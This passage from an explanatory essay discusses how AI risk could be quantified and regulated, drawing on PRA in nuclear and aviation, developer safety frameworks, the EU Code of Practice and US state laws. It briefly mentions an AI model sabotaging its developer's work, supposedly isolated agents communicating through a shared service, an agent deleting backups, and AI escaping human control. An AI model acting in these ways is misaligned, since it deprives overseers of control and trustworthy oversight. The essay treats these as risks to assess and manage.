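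They consider three possible justifications. The first is past cases, which car insurers use. But AI has never caused an extinction, and neither the extinction of animals nor the industrial revolution is a close enough comparison. The second is a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can calculate what size of impact would cause a global catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, for which no such theory exists. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median among forecasting specialists was 0.38%.

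Ordinary forecasting questions are a poor test of skill with rare events, so a good track record doesn't show whom to believe about them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million questions to show which was better. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating small risks is impossible to detect.

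That conclusion is too strong. The test needs so many questions because few of them concern rare events. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 500 unrelated events a 1% probability and none of them happened. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that result would be only 0.7%. Researchers could therefore detect forecasters who greatly exaggerate small probabilities by asking only about rare events. The main objection still holds, because researchers wouldn't know whether someone who is good at predicting dam failures is any good at predicting human extinction.

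A reader replied to the essay that uncertain estimates could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they set aside arguments that the estimates are too low. This is a defensible political principle about when governments may limit freedom, but the unreliability of the estimates doesn't establish it. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a prediction about the same unprecedented event.

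They advise choosing policies that would be helpful at any plausible level of risk, even a negligible one. That would work for cheap precautions with other benefits, such as better computer security, but it is less helpful for expensive ones. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths and a 1% chance means 80 million. Both would justify a large research budget, but someone deciding whether to halt AI development might reasonably want to know which was closer to the truth.

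Another reader pointed out that every estimate of this kind depends on the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth, and engineers were certain to deflect it, the probability of disaster would be almost zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the mission for that reason. An estimate of the risk from AI can be low for the same reason, so it is useful only if the forecaster states which precautions it assumes.

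### The case for numbers

People who avoid numbers still have to compare risks, and they are still guessing when they use vague words. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use the story to show how differently people interpret the same number. The number was still useful, because nobody would have discovered that difference if she had only called herself an optimist.

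Touzet and colleagues give other reasons to use numbers. Numbers let a company compare two safeguards and see which step of an attack becomes easier with AI. Analysts can combine numerical estimates, state how confident they are in each, and decide which one to study next. They can also check the estimates against incidents and trials, which could show that a forecast of 284 successful ransomware attacks a year was wrong but could almost never disprove a forecast of "moderate" risk.

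A sceptic can answer that all of this depends on the model. If the model omits the most likely path to disaster, a comparison of two safeguards is worthless, and a company may trust it more because it looks scientific. Leaving out the numbers might make the manager more cautious, but it would not add the missing path to the model.

Supporters and critics of numerical risk estimates disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the forecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly speculated and had no quantitative models. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and they support forecasts of measurable things such as AI's economic effects. A model of cybercrime that lists its inputs meets much of this demand. Their objection applies most strongly to a survey's average estimate of the chance of human extinction, which readers can't break down into inputs or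 test.

### Fixed rules alongside probabilities

Industries that use PRA rarely rely on it alone. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements.

Nuclear plants still have to survive a fixed list of severe accidents, as they did before PRA. For example, the operator has to show that emergency cooling would protect the core after a sudden break in the cooling system, even if the worst single failure happened at the same time. The test is pass or fail, however unlikely the accident is. Analysts then use PRA to look for combinations of smaller failures that the list leaves out.

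The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed", meaning that the calculated risk is one consideration among several. Its guide for operators who want to change a plant's licence, Regulatory Guide 1.174, treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small. It normally rules out an increase of more than one in 100,000 per year. An operator whose change meets the numerical limit must also comply with the existing rules, keep several layers of defence, maintain safety margins and monitor the effect of the change. An operator could not remove the containment building just because a PRA showed that the core was very unlikely to melt.

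Aviation regulators also combine fixed requirements with numerical targets. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, and a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators don't apply this figure directly to software, because nobody could test a program for long enough to demonstrate it. Instead, they require manufacturers to design, review and test code more strictly when its failure would have more serious consequences. This gives good reason for confidence in the software but doesn't measure how often it will fail.

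The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines are watertight and can recover from flooding, goes further and rejects PRA as evidence because nobody can verify the probabilities. Engineers have to supply measurements and test results instead. Touzet and colleagues report that submarine engineers still use probabilities for new hazards with no track record, such as lithium-ion battery fires.

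They recommend a mixture for AI too, with fixed guarantees against the most severe harms and probabilities for the rest. They argue that the probability of some harms "must" be zero. No nuclear or aviation rule achieves zero probability, because a plant that survives every accident on the list can still melt down in some other way. They also accept that nobody can yet prove how an AI model will behave, so they want more research on AI that engineers can verify.

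Until such research succeeds, fixed rules are easier to apply to an AI model's surroundings than to the model itself. For example, an engineer can check that a coding agent's password doesn't give it access to a backup, even though the company can't prove that the agent will never try to delete the backup. Such checks can fail, as OpenAI found when its supposedly isolated agents communicated through a shared service.

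### What AI developers publish

Leading AI developers mostly describe their limits in terms of what a model can do. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to assess severe risks and set thresholds for them. Jackson and colleagues note that companies have since published safety frameworks. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add once a model has them.

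Touzet and colleagues also found that published assessments were largely limited to measuring capabilities, which are only one input to a risk estimate. Without the rest of the calculation, a company can still use a threshold to decide when to act, but not to estimate how much risk remains after it has acted.

Some developers also publish arguments about the remaining risk. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and METR, which reviewed the report, agreed with that overall conclusion. Readers can examine the reasoning, and an outside review makes it harder for a company to overlook a weak step. But one reader might take "very low" to mean one in a thousand while another takes it to mean one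 in a million, so a company could describe a later model's risk in the same words even if it were ten times higher.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for combining the two, and they doubt that the Act should be read as multiplying them. The Act bans some uses, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions, without a case-by-case assessment of how likely harm is. They conclude that the Act puts severity before probability.

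Whether a regulator screens risks first by probability or by severity can change which ones it examines. Suppose one AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage in a year, an expected loss of $1 million, and another has a 50% chance of causing $1 million, an expected loss of $500,000. A regulator who starts by dismissing every probability below 1% will never examine the first system, and one who starts by dismissing every loss below $100 million will never examine the second. For catastrophic risks, starting with severity is safer and saves regulators from estimating thousands of probabilities that hardly matter.

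Developers of the most advanced models can comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may choose another way to comply, and that the European Commission has enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. Developers who follow the Code must do both risk modelling and risk estimation. According to Georgetown University's research centre CSET, modelling means working out how a scenario might unfold after release, and estimation means assessing the probability and severity of each risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them.

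The Code comes close to requiring a number for the risk, but a developer can avoid giving one. Validaitor, a company that helps others comply with AI rules, says estimates may take the form of a risk matrix or a probability distribution. A developer could therefore use a matrix to rate an AI-aided epidemic as "unlikely" and "catastrophic", even though these terms are ambiguous.

The Code is more demanding about dates. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones. They may give "time ranges or probability distributions", and must state their assumptions. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatory companies discussed combining their forecasts into an industry-wide view. Forecasts of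 dates are easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe, because once the date passes, developers can see whether they have a model in that tier.

California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophic risk but not for its likelihood. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. Developers may have many such risks to assess if a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing more than 50 people counts, but few if the chance must be at least 1 in 100.

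Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, along with summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They can meet all of these requirements without giving a probability. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a cautious lawyer might prefer words to numbers. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer who publishes an honest estimate and explains it should have some protection if the estimate is wrong.

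New York's RAISE Act doesn't require a probability either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which describes the New York bill as it stood in October 2025, says that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A court can apply this test of legal responsibility without calculating a probability. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

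### Proposals that would require a number

Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter system, closer to nuclear regulation. Developers would estimate the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of damage, independent experts would audit the estimate, and a regulator would compare it with a preset limit before allowing the model's release. The audit would make it harder for developers to choose favourable assumptions. The limit would also have to allow for uncertainty. Righetti's median estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-aided epidemic was 1.0%, but the 90% range ran from 0.15% to 13%. A 2% limit would be above the median but well below the top of the range.

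The physicist Max Tegmark made a narrower proposal in 2025. He urged AI companies to calculate the probability that a highly advanced AI would escape human control. He called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who considered whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. The AI probability is harder to calculate because nobody has a theory of how an AI system acquires its goals that is comparable to what Compton's colleagues knew about nuclear reactions, which was enough to work out whether such a fire could sustain itself. If several companies published their calculations, the main benefit would be that outsiders could see where the companies' assumptions differed.

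Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose tracking risk continuously against a risk budget, which is the largest expected harm that a system is allowed to cause. They divide the budget between the system's data, hardware and models, and use the system's behaviour to estimate how much each part is using.

Suppose the company allows its coding agent 0.002 permanent data losses a year, split into 0.0005 for data, 0.0005 for hardware and 0.001 for the model. If the estimates are 0.0002, 0.0002 and 0.0014, the total of 0.0018 is within the limit, although the model's estimate is 40% above its share. The rule that Banerjee and Raju adopt requires only the total to stay within the limit, but an engineer would still know to look at the model first.

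Banerjee and Raju call the three-part division a first approximation and accept that the parts can interact, so behaviour alone may not reveal which one caused a problem. The division also leaves out human oversight and the tools an agent can use, unless someone adds them. For the coding agent, these include the human reviewer and the agent's access to the backups. Somebody also has to decide how much harm to allow, because monitoring can't determine that.
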